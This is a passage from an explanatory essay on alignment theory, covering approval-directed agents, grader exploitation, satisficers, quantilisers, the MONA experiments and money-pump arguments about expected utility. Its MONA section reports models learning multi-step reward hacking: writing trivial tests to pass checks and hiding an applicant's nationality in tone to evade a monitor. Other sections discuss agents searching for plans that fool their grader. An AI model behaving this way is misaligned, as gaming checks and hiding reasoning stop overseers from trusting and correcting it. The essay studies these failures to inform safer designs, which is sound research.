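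Turner told tailcalled that value-child would also be in trouble if somebody who wanted to minimise hard work controlled everything he saw. That person would choose evidence that led the boy, through his own thinking, to plans that fool him. Turner claims that value-child does not do this to himself, which gives no assurance about an agent in an environment where someone else is looking for its weaknesses.

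## An agent that does what its overseer would rate highest

Some designers have proposed giving an AI system a motive like evaluation-child's. In 2014 Christiano described approval-directed agents, which do whatever an overseer would rate highest. Turner lists them among the designs his argument rules out. Shah thinks such a system could turn out well if its grader were good enough.

### Hugh and Arthur

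Christiano's example has a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions open to Arthur now, and $R(a)$ is Hugh's considered rating of action $a$. Arthur predicts these ratings, so Hugh does not have to look at the actions himself. In chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think good, even if Arthur can see a better one that Hugh would not understand. Arthur's decisions are therefore only as good as those of the weaker player.

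Hugh's ratings have to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur has to cross a river. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it expects Hugh to know whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the best option and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead give a detour 0.995 when the bridge is safe, its expected rating rises to $0.99 \times 0.995 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.995$. This is higher than the 0.99 for driving, so Arthur takes the detour.

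Christiano wanted to avoid giving a machine a fixed goal that might be wrong, because the machine might never correct the mistake and would have a reason to hide it from its users. Hugh also needs less wisdom than an overseer who judged outcomes, because he only has to evaluate the next action and not the whole future. He can approve changes to Arthur's design, including a switch to a better overseer, so he and Arthur can improve in small steps. Christiano also expected mistakes to be mild. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave half-heartedly but would not turn against him.

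One commenter imagined running a simulated Hugh on every option and objected that Arthur would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving it. Someone, probably Christiano, replied that this happens only if Hugh rates whole sequences. If Hugh rates single actions, Arthur looks for single actions that Hugh would approve. The replier conceded that a wide enough search will still find actions that Hugh misjudges, and said that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever generates the options.

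Christiano's essay had already suggested making Arthur's thinking approval-directed as well, as a further protection. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for his own blind spots. The commenter thought that this only moved Hugh's errors down a level.

### Turner's case

Christiano wrote that if the agent, Arthur, turned out smarter than his overseer, Hugh, expected, the only problem would be that Arthur could not use all his intelligence. Turner quotes a version of this claim and disagrees. His evaluation-child uses his extra intelligence to discover what his mother overrates, and Turner expects the same of any clever agent whose only aim is a high rating.

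He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is reasonably smarter. These figures are his personal judgement. His main reason is that checking a plan is normally easier than inventing one, but not when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to fool it.

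Turner concedes that the problem is mild when the agent has only a small set of actions. If one action in a million would fool Hugh, a list of ten has about a 0.001% chance of containing one. But Turner expects serious trouble if an action can be something like three paragraphs of English. Two hundred words chosen from a vocabulary of a thousand can make $10^{600}$ different texts, and Hugh would have to rate every one sensibly, even though nearly all are gibberish.

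Turner adds that a simulated judge who sees one plan at a time must score it without knowing what scores he would give the others, which is a problem even if no plan fools him. He might rate the kindness of helping at a soup kitchen at 20 or at 0.1, and another copy of him, looking at a plan for political activism, might use a different scale. An actor that can foresee how each copy will reason could pick whichever plan happens to get an inflated score.

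He also objects that the design sets two parts of one system against each other, because the actor tries to trick the grader, which tries not to be tricked. He compares it to releasing a superintelligent sociopath who cares only about making toasters, in a world arranged so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds. He thinks it is unwise to look for such an arrangement, though one may exist, when you could try to build something that cares about diamonds.

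### Improving the grader and the actor together

A clever enough actor might exploit a fixed grader, so one proposal is to improve both. At every stage $t$, the designers would make sure that the actor $A_t$ cannot exploit the grader $G_t$. One commenter on Christiano's essay thought the main attraction of approval was that the overseer needs to be only slightly smarter than the agent at each stage, provided that the agent has no information hidden from the overseer.

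Turner replies that the scheme probably fails at the first stage. He suspects that a human-level grader cannot withstand a human-level actor that knows how it grades and wants only a high mark, and he sees no reason why the grader would fare better as both get smarter. He is equally sceptical about penalising the actor for thinking about the grader's weaknesses, because applying the penalty requires reading the actor's thoughts, and the actor might find a way to fool whatever reads them.

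### Shah's defence of strong graders

Shah would use a strong grader to oversee an AI during training and accept whatever motives the training produced. He does not propose aiming for a grader-optimiser, but he thinks it would be acceptable if the AI ended up wanting high ratings from that grader. The grader could have flaws, as long as this particular AI could not exploit them.

Shah thinks the design looks hopeless mainly because people imagine a weak grader. Suppose an AI proposes to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. A grader that sees only the finished plan can't tell what the sequence is for. A diamond-seeking values-executor can, because it evaluates the plan with the same knowledge it used to produce it. Shah proposes showing the grader all the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the AI's whole training history. This is difficult, but he argues that the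 builders of a values-executor need it too, or they may reward pictures of diamonds by mistake.

Turner's side can answer that a values-executor needs accurate ratings only during training, whereas a grader-optimiser will keep testing its grader indefinitely as it grows more intelligent. Shah replies that a good grader would reject any plan that made the AI much smarter without improving the grader to match, but would approve plans to make the grader wiser or to work out how to align the AI's successor. A values-executor needs similar caution about becoming smarter, and Shah expects that caution to be no easier to instil in a values-executor than in a grader-optimiser.

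The commenter who was probably Foster thought the values-executor still had an advantage, because its designers only have to make it care about diamonds. The designers of a grader-optimiser have to make it care about the grader's ratings and also build a grader it can't exploit. Shah agreed that this would be a good argument if instilling values and building such a grader were independent tasks, but he thinks both are hard because it is hard to judge an AI's plans accurately. Designers who can't judge plans will reward the wrong ones and instil the wrong values, while designers who can judge them already have a strong grader.

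He admitted that this is a loose argument. Designers might be able to instil good values by judging plans fairly well, while a grader that the actor constantly tries to exploit would have to judge them almost perfectly. The difference could be large. If a grader misjudges one plan in a hundred at random, 99% of the rewards in training still go to the right behaviour, but an actor that can find the misjudged plans will propose one every time.

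Shah asked in return for a story in which a grader-optimiser causes a bad outcome, with no equally likely counterpart for a values-executor. A story about an AI that hacks its brain to feel that it has lots of diamonds would not count, because training could also produce an AI that values the sight of diamonds and hacks its brain to see them.

Turner's main reply was again that only the grader-optimiser goes looking for errors. Hardening the grader against this search takes effort that he thinks designers could avoid. He guessed that he and Shah would rate a grader-optimiser as extremely hard and very hard respectively to get good results from, even after someone had built one as intended. They would both call it merely hard for a values-executor. (Shah was not sure that he understood the categories well enough to agree.)

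Foster supposed that people might one day read an AI's reasoning reliably. They could then catch a grader-optimiser whenever it planned to trick its grader, but they would have to keep watching, because being caught would not serve the AI's goal. He thought it would be better to use the same ability to give the AI the right values. Shah answered that people often do not know which values those are. They may want the AI only to do some scientific work, or to help them think about what they want. He suspected that some third design would suit such tasks, but if he had to choose between a grader-optimiser and an AI given values, he would choose the grader-optimiser. By the end, neither thought it obvious which design was better, although Foster still leaned towards giving the AI values.

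The argument may matter less in practice than it seems to. Shah wanted to continue work on debate and iterated amplification, two methods of using AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. Turner agreed that these methods would probably produce agents with direct goals, whatever the designers intended, and he welcomed this. If so, a strong grader is useful for training an AI, even though the AI will never aim for high ratings from it.

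### A judge who approves one program

Turner's objection also applies to imaginary graders, however wise, so he rejects an AI that looks for the plan a simulated superintelligent civilisation would rate highest. He does not apply it to an AI that somehow works out which program a wise and altruistic branch of humanity would recommend, runs that program and shuts itself off. However, he gave this approach almost no chance of working in time.

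Wei Dai pointed out that the first design can imitate the second. The simulated judges could work out which program they would recommend, then rate the plan "run this program and shut down" 1 and every other plan 0. They would only need to compare two pieces of text, so no plan could fool them, and the first design would be at least as safe as the second.

Turner called this a good point and accepted it on conditions. The judges must not read the plan before they compare the texts, because the plan might influence them. They have no memory of other plans, so they must also work out each time what their answer is for. He agreed that the argument seems to work if simply comparing the texts is enough. But the judges may also need to understand the actor well enough to be sure that it will interpret the text as it appears to them, rather than as a dangerous program written in another language.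 Turner doubted that they could do this, and tentatively still preferred the second design.

The example resembles the grader that approves only one way of chewing bubble gum, except that the approved plan could be one the designers would never have thought of. The judges do all the planning, and the search only retrieves their answer. The example shows that a grader can be safe under unlimited search if it is wise enough to ignore almost everything it is shown, though Wei Dai did not present it as a realistic way to build an AI.

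### Accepting a plan that is good enough

If the highest-scored plan is the most suspicious one, an agent could choose a plan with a lower score. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough.

The earlier planner's grader adds an ordinary error to each plan's true value, but one plan in a million scores above 10 even though it is worth −10. A satisficer with this grader looks at plans in random order and carries out the first one that scores above a threshold.

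| Threshold | Plans examined on average | Chance of choosing a fooling plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 0.006% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 4,900 | 0.5% | 2.61 |
| 6 | 83,000 | 8% | 2.06 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | −10 |

With a threshold of 5, the satisficer does much better than the planner that took the highest of a million scores and averaged −5.06. But the designers can choose 5 only if they know how common the fooling plans are. Designers who did not know about them would see only that higher thresholds produce higher scores.

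The threshold also doesn't determine which of the acceptable plans the agent carries out. Turner considered choosing among them at random but worried that most might be dangerous, because a plan that succeeds in a few steps can continue in any way and so has many versions. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions at each of twenty steps. If an honest method needs fifteen particular steps, the other five can be anything, which gives $10^5$ plans. If launching a superintelligence that persuades the grader needs only five particular steps, there are $10^{15}$ plans that begin that way. An agent choosing at random is then ten billion times as likely to launch the superintelligence as to use the honest method.

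Modest goals can also lead to drastic plans. One critic of these proposals imagined an AI that wants to make only a few trillion paperclips. People might shut it down before it finished, so the surest way to reach its target could be to get rid of them. A satisficer might also build a second AI that maximises paperclips, since that plan would easily meet its threshold.

### Drawing from the best of a trusted distribution

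Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, which limits maximisation by taking into account which actions are normal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduces her example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The forum post *when to use quantilization* defines a $q$-quantiliser as an agent that sorts the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The base distribution might be the actions that a careful person would take.

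Suppose a careful trader is equally likely to make any of 10,000 trades, one of which would cause a crash costing £1 billion. A program ranks the trades using a profit forecast that ignores crashes, and it ranks this trade first.

| Method | Chance of the crash | Expected cost of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the trader | 1 in 10,000 | £100,000 |
| Pick at random from the top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | £1 million |
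| Pick at random from the top 1% | 1 in 100 | £10 million |
| Take the top trade | certain | £1 billion |

Picking from the top 10% makes no trade more than ten times as likely as it was before. The same reasoning applies to any cost $c$ that is never negative. If the base distribution $D$ gives an action probability $D(a)$, the quantiliser $Q$ gives it at most $D(a)/q$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

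The designers only need to know that the harm is low on average when somebody acts normally, not what the harm is or which actions cause it. *When to use quantilization* justifies this by saying that teachers may leave some failures out of a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. According to the post, quantilising gives the best guaranteed result if the designers know nothing about the omitted part except that it can only do harm.

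A satisficer that chooses at random from all possible plans also takes a top fraction, but of a distribution that nobody has reason to trust. Turner, whose doubts about quantilisers start with this problem, asked what the base distribution should be and whether any top fraction of all possible plans would consist mostly of plans that really make diamonds.

Even with a trusted base distribution, it is hard for a quantiliser to get much done. A smaller $q$ makes it more effective but also riskier, as *explained simply quantilizers* notes. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantiliser is more dangerous than the model supplying its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it uses a lot of computation for the advantage it gives. A program has to generate about a thousand actions to get one from the top thousandth. Another critic argued that a quantiliser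 is practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser whose strategy must fit in $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, or about 10 bits for the top thousandth.

The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of twenty steps, a sequence of actions can become up to $10^{20}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. The agent could instead pick once from the top 10% of twenty-step plans, which limits the factor to ten, but then the designers need a trusted distribution over complete plans.

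### Experiments with approval and a short horizon

Shah was later the senior author of *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which studies "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method based partly on approval. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, such as disabling a camera now to cheat later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, including rewards that the agent gets by cheating. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward, $r^I$, and with an overseer's approval, $r^A$, which is an estimate of how useful the action will be later:

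$$\text{ordinary training:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps. It gains nothing by preparing a trick that the overseer doesn't understand, because the preparatory step gets no credit for the later reward.

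The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model had checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, for instance with the same correct answer every time, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It got high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model got lower rewards and did better on the good tests. (The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.)

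In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances favourably when a teacher was Welsh and as worrying when the teacher was English. It scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers switched the nationalities. The MONA model did about as well as possible without that information, and the switch made no difference to its score.

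The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The results were much the same, and the researchers suspect this is because the model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about training against a monitor than it first appears, but the model still clearly used nationality without saying so.

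The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a simple grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. If pushing in one box took 10 steps and the trick took 25, the agent would earn 0.90 for the first and 1.75 for the second. Agents trained to look far ahead learned the trick, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. Its approval signal came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which is a generous assumption. When the researchers added noise to the signal, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

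In one version of the loan experiment, the overseer judged a rewritten application by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and seeing how well the resulting decision scored. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the application's tone, and the cheating returned. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether an action looks good to the overseer beforehand, not on what happens afterwards. Very capable forecasters, such as traders in a prediction market, could cause similar trouble if they noticed the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score without mentioning the reason. This complicates Shah's case for strong graders, since a better forecast of reward is not necessarily a better judgement of whether the action is acceptable.

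*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between MONA and ordinary training in the published version of that setting. It also introduced several approval signals learned from data, as a first step towards measuring how much less protection MONA gives as approval comes to depend on outcomes. At the extreme, if approval repeats the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

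MONA mostly does not address Turner's objection to approval-directed agents. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence the present approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. In the programming task, the model could also cheat in a single action by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The method constrains only what training rewards, and an agent might have acquired other motives elsewhere.

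Its practical advice does fit Turner's concession about small sets of actions. It advises designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and too small to do unacceptable harm on its own. The drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have given it a low rating.

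## A trader who cannot be exploited

Satisficers and quantilisers are designed not to maximise expected utility. According to a well-known argument, very capable agents will maximise it, because an agent that doesn't is open to deals in which it gives something up and gets nothing back. If the argument works, it answers the sceptic who asked Turner what else a smart agent could be doing.

### Three dollars for nothing

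Suppose Ruth, an art collector, owns a landscape and has 100 dollars. A dealer owns a portrait and a still life. Ruth prefers the portrait to the landscape, the still life to the portrait, and the landscape to the still life. In each case she would pay a dollar to swap the painting she likes less for the one she prefers.

| | Painting Ruth holds | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Landscape | $100 |
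| After the first swap | Portrait | $99 |
| After the second swap | Still life | $98 |
| After the third swap | Landscape | $97 |

Ruth ends with the painting she started with and three dollars less. The dealer has his own two paintings back, so he can begin again. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

A trader can lose as Ruth did without announcing a circular preference. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most two. If she had kept to any single rate of exchange, she would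 have refused at least one of these trades.

Ruth could avoid being exploited by thinking ahead. Suppose she knows which three offers are coming, and that the dealer will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can see that she would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with the landscape and three dollars less, while refusing it would leave her with the portrait and one dollar less. She prefers the portrait, so she stops after the first swap.

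In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore recommends a pump that works on people who think ahead. The dealer starts by telling Ruth that he will leave if she pays him a dollar. If she refuses, he will offer her the still life for her landscape, free of charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer her the portrait for the landscape, also free.

Ruth works backwards. She would accept the portrait, because she prefers it to the landscape. When the dealer offers the still life, she would therefore be choosing between the still life and the portrait, and she would take the still life. So her choice now is between the still life and her landscape with a dollar less. She prefers the landscape by more than a dollar, so she pays. She could have kept the landscape for nothing by refusing every offer.

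### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit expected utility. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Write $X \succeq Y$ if the agent likes lottery $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ if it likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$ but not the other way round. Write $pX + (1-p)Z$ for a lottery that gives $X$ with probability $p$ and otherwise $Z$. The four axioms, which apply to all lotteries $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, are:

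- Completeness: $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$.
- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
- Independence: if $X \succ Y$ and $0 < p < 1$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ that gives each outcome a number such that, for all lotteries,

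$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_{o} P_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_{o} P_Y(o)\,u(o).$$

Here $P_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $X$, and each lottery has finitely many possible outcomes.

Ruth's preferences break transitivity, while an example of Gustafsson's breaks independence. Suppose Ruth would rather have a million dollars for certain than a one-in-two chance of three million. She would also rather have a one-in-three chance of three million than a two-in-three chance of one million, since she risks getting nothing either way. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, her first preference requires the utility of three million to be less than twice that of one million, and her second requires it to be more than twice.

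A dealer can exploit this. Ruth holds a ticket that gives her a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for three million dollars, so her chance of winning is one in three. The dealer says that if she reaches the toss, he will offer her a million dollars for the ticket. She knows she would accept, which would leave her with a two-in-three chance of one million, and today she likes that less than a one-in-three chance of three million. So she pays him a dollar not to make the offer, although she could have turned it down later for free.

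| Axiom | Preference that breaks it | What the dealer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ruth cannot rank two things, and a dollar does not settle it | Swap one for the other and back again for a dollar, if she lets him |
| Transitivity | Her taste in paintings is circular | Charge her a dollar to leave |
| Independence | She changes her mind about a gamble when it becomes part of a longer one | Charge her not to make a later offer |
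| Continuity | She will not accept any risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar | Charge a fixed sum to remove a risk as small as he likes |

The last row is not a true money pump, because Ruth gets something for her money, if only a tiny reduction in risk. Gustafsson calls his argument for continuity almost a money-pump argument. The argument for transitivity also depends on completeness. Circles like Ruth's can be pumped without assuming completeness, but transitivity also covers cases where some preferences are ties.

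### From avoiding losses to expected utility

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines. In a 2008 talk, published as the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that any agent must "behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of something or be vulnerable to exploitation. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles.

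Omohundro also explained why he expected machines to avoid this. Business rivals and competing species exploit each other's irrational habits, which puts pressure on people and animals to lose them. But this pressure only acts on weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting. A machine that redesigns itself would consider every possible weakness and would want to remove them all, unless doing so took too many resources. Omohundro argued that the limit of this process is an agent that behaves like the rational agent of economics.

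Yudkowsky's version does not depend on machines redesigning themselves. He presents a family of results which all suggest that if you aren't "shooting yourself in the foot in sense X", you have "coherence property Y". Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives the same inference in reverse. If we can't view an agent's behaviour as fitting a consistent ordering of preferences, the agent must be following a strategy that another available strategy beats.

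Thornley (2023) objected in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but neither the axioms nor the conclusion is about losses. The complete class theorem, which writers also often cite, is about strategies that do worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments therefore have to supply the step from avoiding losses to satisfying the axioms, and they rely on further assumptions about how agents choose.

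A commenter, probably Shah, thought it was odd to define "coherence theorem" so narrowly that none exists, and offered a small one of his own. Let $m(x, y)$ be the price that an agent would pay to move from situation $x$ to situation $y$. If nobody can lead the agent round a circle and make a profit, then

$$m(x,y) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ m(y,z) > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(z,x) < 0,$$

because otherwise the three prices would add up to a profit. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but replied that it rules out only circles, which is less than the transitivity axiom requires. As the commenter himself pointed out, it also takes completeness for granted, because the agent has a price for every move. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left out an assumption.

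### The egg and the album

Thornley doubts the completeness axiom most. Suppose Ruth owns a Fabergé egg, and a dealer has found her long-lost wedding album. She does not prefer either to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but she still wouldn't know which to choose. Thornley and Gustafsson call this a preferential gap.

The dealer offers her the album for the egg. She has no preference against the swap, so she may accept. Then he offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against this swap either, since a dollar is too little to make her prefer keeping the album. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the egg she started with and a dollar less.

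Ruth's preferences don't require her to do this. To prevent it, Thornley proposes the rule that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Ruth turned down the egg when she took the album. The egg with a dollar less is worse than the egg, so the rule forbids the second swap and she keeps the album.

Thornley also shows that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as she knows what offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose she has turned down $A$ and must now choose between $B$ and $C$. The rule could make her act against her preferences only if it forbade $B$ for being worse than $A$ and left her with $C$, which is worse than $B$. But then, by transitivity, $C$ would also be worse than $A$, and she would have foreseen this and taken $A$.

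Gustafsson describes a stronger money pump against people with preferential gaps. The dealer announces four offers, and makes each one only if Ruth has refused the earlier ones.

| Offer | What Ruth has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay a dollar and the dealer leaves | Egg, a dollar poorer |
| 2. Pay two dollars and the dealer leaves | Egg, two dollars poorer |
| 3. Swap the egg for the album | Album |
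| 4. Swap the egg for the album and pay a dollar | Album, a dollar poorer |

At the fourth offer she might go either way. If she refuses the third, she may therefore end up with the album and a dollar less, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the album, so a cautious person would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg with two dollars less and the album, and again she might go either way. If she refuses the first, she may therefore end up with the egg and two dollars less, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the egg with one dollar less. So she accepts the first offer and pays the dollar, even though she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four.

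Thornley's rule blocks this pump as well. If Ruth has turned down the egg with one dollar less, she will not take it with two dollars less. If she has turned down the album, she will not take it with a dollar less. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer, and she ends up with either the egg or the album, and with all her money.

Gustafsson's pump works only if Ruth ignores what she has turned down. He assumes that a rational person considers only the options still open to her, so once Ruth has swapped the egg, it should not affect what she does with the album. He also argues that people who escape a pump by sticking to a plan must either act against their preferences, which is irrational, or change them and so concede that the old ones were faulty.

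Someone who agrees with Gustafsson could say that a person who follows Thornley's rule has changed her preferences, because she reliably chooses the album over the egg with a dollar less. But she makes that choice only after giving up the egg. If a stranger offered her the same two things as a gift, she might take either. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine will lose money has less reason than Gustafsson to ask whether it is rational to consider past options. A machine that keeps a record of the options it has turned down can follow the rule and will not lose money to these dealers.

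The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* notes that some proposals for AI systems that accept being switched off rely on incomplete preferences. If a machine has a preferential gap between running for a short time and running for a long time, it won't give up anything to change when people switch it off. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, while still collecting coins effectively in both. If capable agents had to have complete preferences, these designs would fail as the agents improved.

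### A committee with vetoes

In 2019 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave a different reason for thinking that an agent can be safe from money pumps without having a utility function. He compared such an agent to a market, in which traders with different goals exchange goods whenever both sides benefit. Nobody can easily pump money out of an efficient market, yet the market need not behave like one person with one set of preferences. Its behaviour also depends on which traders hold the wealth, which changes over time.

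The simplest case is a committee of two subagents. One cares about the resale value of Ruth's possessions and the other about their sentimental value. The committee accepts a trade only if at least one of them gains and neither loses. The first subagent vetoes trading the egg for the album, and the second vetoes trading the album for the egg. The committee therefore keeps whichever it already has, and no single ranking of the two explains its choices. But a dealer cannot lead it through a cycle of trades that ends in a loss, because no trade it accepts leaves either subagent worse off.

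Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that such a committee would have a reason to change. Suppose two offers are coming, one after the other:

| | Resale subagent | Sentimental subagent |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | +6 | −1 |
| Second offer | −1 | +6 |
| Both together | +5 | +5 |

The committee rejects each offer because one subagent objects, although both subagents would gain if it accepted both offers. They would do better to agree beforehand to accept any offer whose numbers add up to more than zero. A committee that keeps this agreement maximises the sum of its members' utilities, so it has a single utility function.

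This reply is a reason to expect committees to become more like a single agent, but only if their subagents can foresee the offers and bind themselves. Otherwise the resale subagent would take its six points and then veto the second offer. The subagents also have to agree on an exchange rate between their two kinds of value. The section after next covers how several motives in one mind might reach such agreements.

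### Would a capable agent bother?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales separates the argument into three premises and rejects each in its simple form. The first is that money pumps support all four axioms, which he rejects because he thinks they do not support continuity. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to model how an AI behaves.

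Breaking continuity might not be a weakness. Bales imagines an AI that promotes wellbeing and regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed sum to reduce the chance of this suffering, however small the reduction. A swindler might try to exploit it by promising an infinite benefit for £100, but the AI would have to consider whether this was the best use of £100 for that purpose, and the swindler is probably lying.

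His second premise is that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. In favour of it, he notes that developers put a great deal of work into making AI competent and drop systems that perform badly. But companies also face fierce competition, and many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank three projects as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
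|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a three-member board decides by majority vote, and two members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A consultant could in principle charge the board a fee to switch from Z to Y, then from Y to X, then from X back to Z, leaving it with the option it started with and less money. Companies still use board votes, presumably because this rarely happens or because voting has other advantages.

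Bales thinks the benefits of satisfying the axioms are smaller than they look. A dealer can exploit Ruth's circular taste only if he knows about it, wants to take advantage of it, and has the right paintings. If he does want to cheat her, he has easier methods, such as selling her a forgery, which consistent preferences would not protect her against.

Consistency also has drawbacks. Developers could use the time they spend making an AI consistent to teach it more about the stock market instead, which might save it more money. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable when the agent distinguishes very many states of the world, although a coarser picture or an approximation makes it manageable. And an AI with circular preferences may not want a consistent successor. Suppose the AI prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. A successor that keeps the first two preferences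 and ranks $A$ above $C$ would pay to get $A$ instead of $C$, which the AI would see as paying for something worse.

More intelligence might even make preferences less consistent. Bales cites observations that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. A mind that notices finer distinctions can have preferences about more things, so more of its preferences can conflict. Bales does not consider this argument decisive. It seems to me weaker than his point about costs, because a more intelligent mind is also better at spotting conflicts once they start to matter.

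Proponents of the argument had already expressed some of Bales's caution. Omohundro expected machines to remove their weaknesses only where this did not take too many resources. Yudkowsky wrote that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but that people might not be able to see a powerful AI's remaining mistakes, so it would look coherent to them. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser.

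An agent can also avoid a loss without changing the preferences that cause it. If Ruth refused to buy back anything she had sold that day, the dealer could not complete the three swaps, even though her preferences among the paintings would still be circular. Pressure to avoid losses could produce a collection of such habits instead of a utility function.

Bales thinks a weaker premise still holds, namely that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet and where someone is likely to exploit them. Those situations might include most of their dealings with people.

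### Wanting the journey

The third premise is that we would learn something useful from knowing that an AI behaves as if it maximises expected utility. Bales rejects this for the reason Shah gave, that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

A traveller who flies abroad and comes home has paid the airline and ended where she started. AI Impacts jokes that the airline could claim to have money-pumped her, but she isn't worried, because she wanted the trip. Ruth might enjoy having a different painting on her wall each week. If so, she has paid three dollars for three changes of picture, and the dealer has not exploited her. In Bales's example with an apple, a banana and a carrot, a person who pays a penny for each swap and ends with the apple again may like different food at different times.

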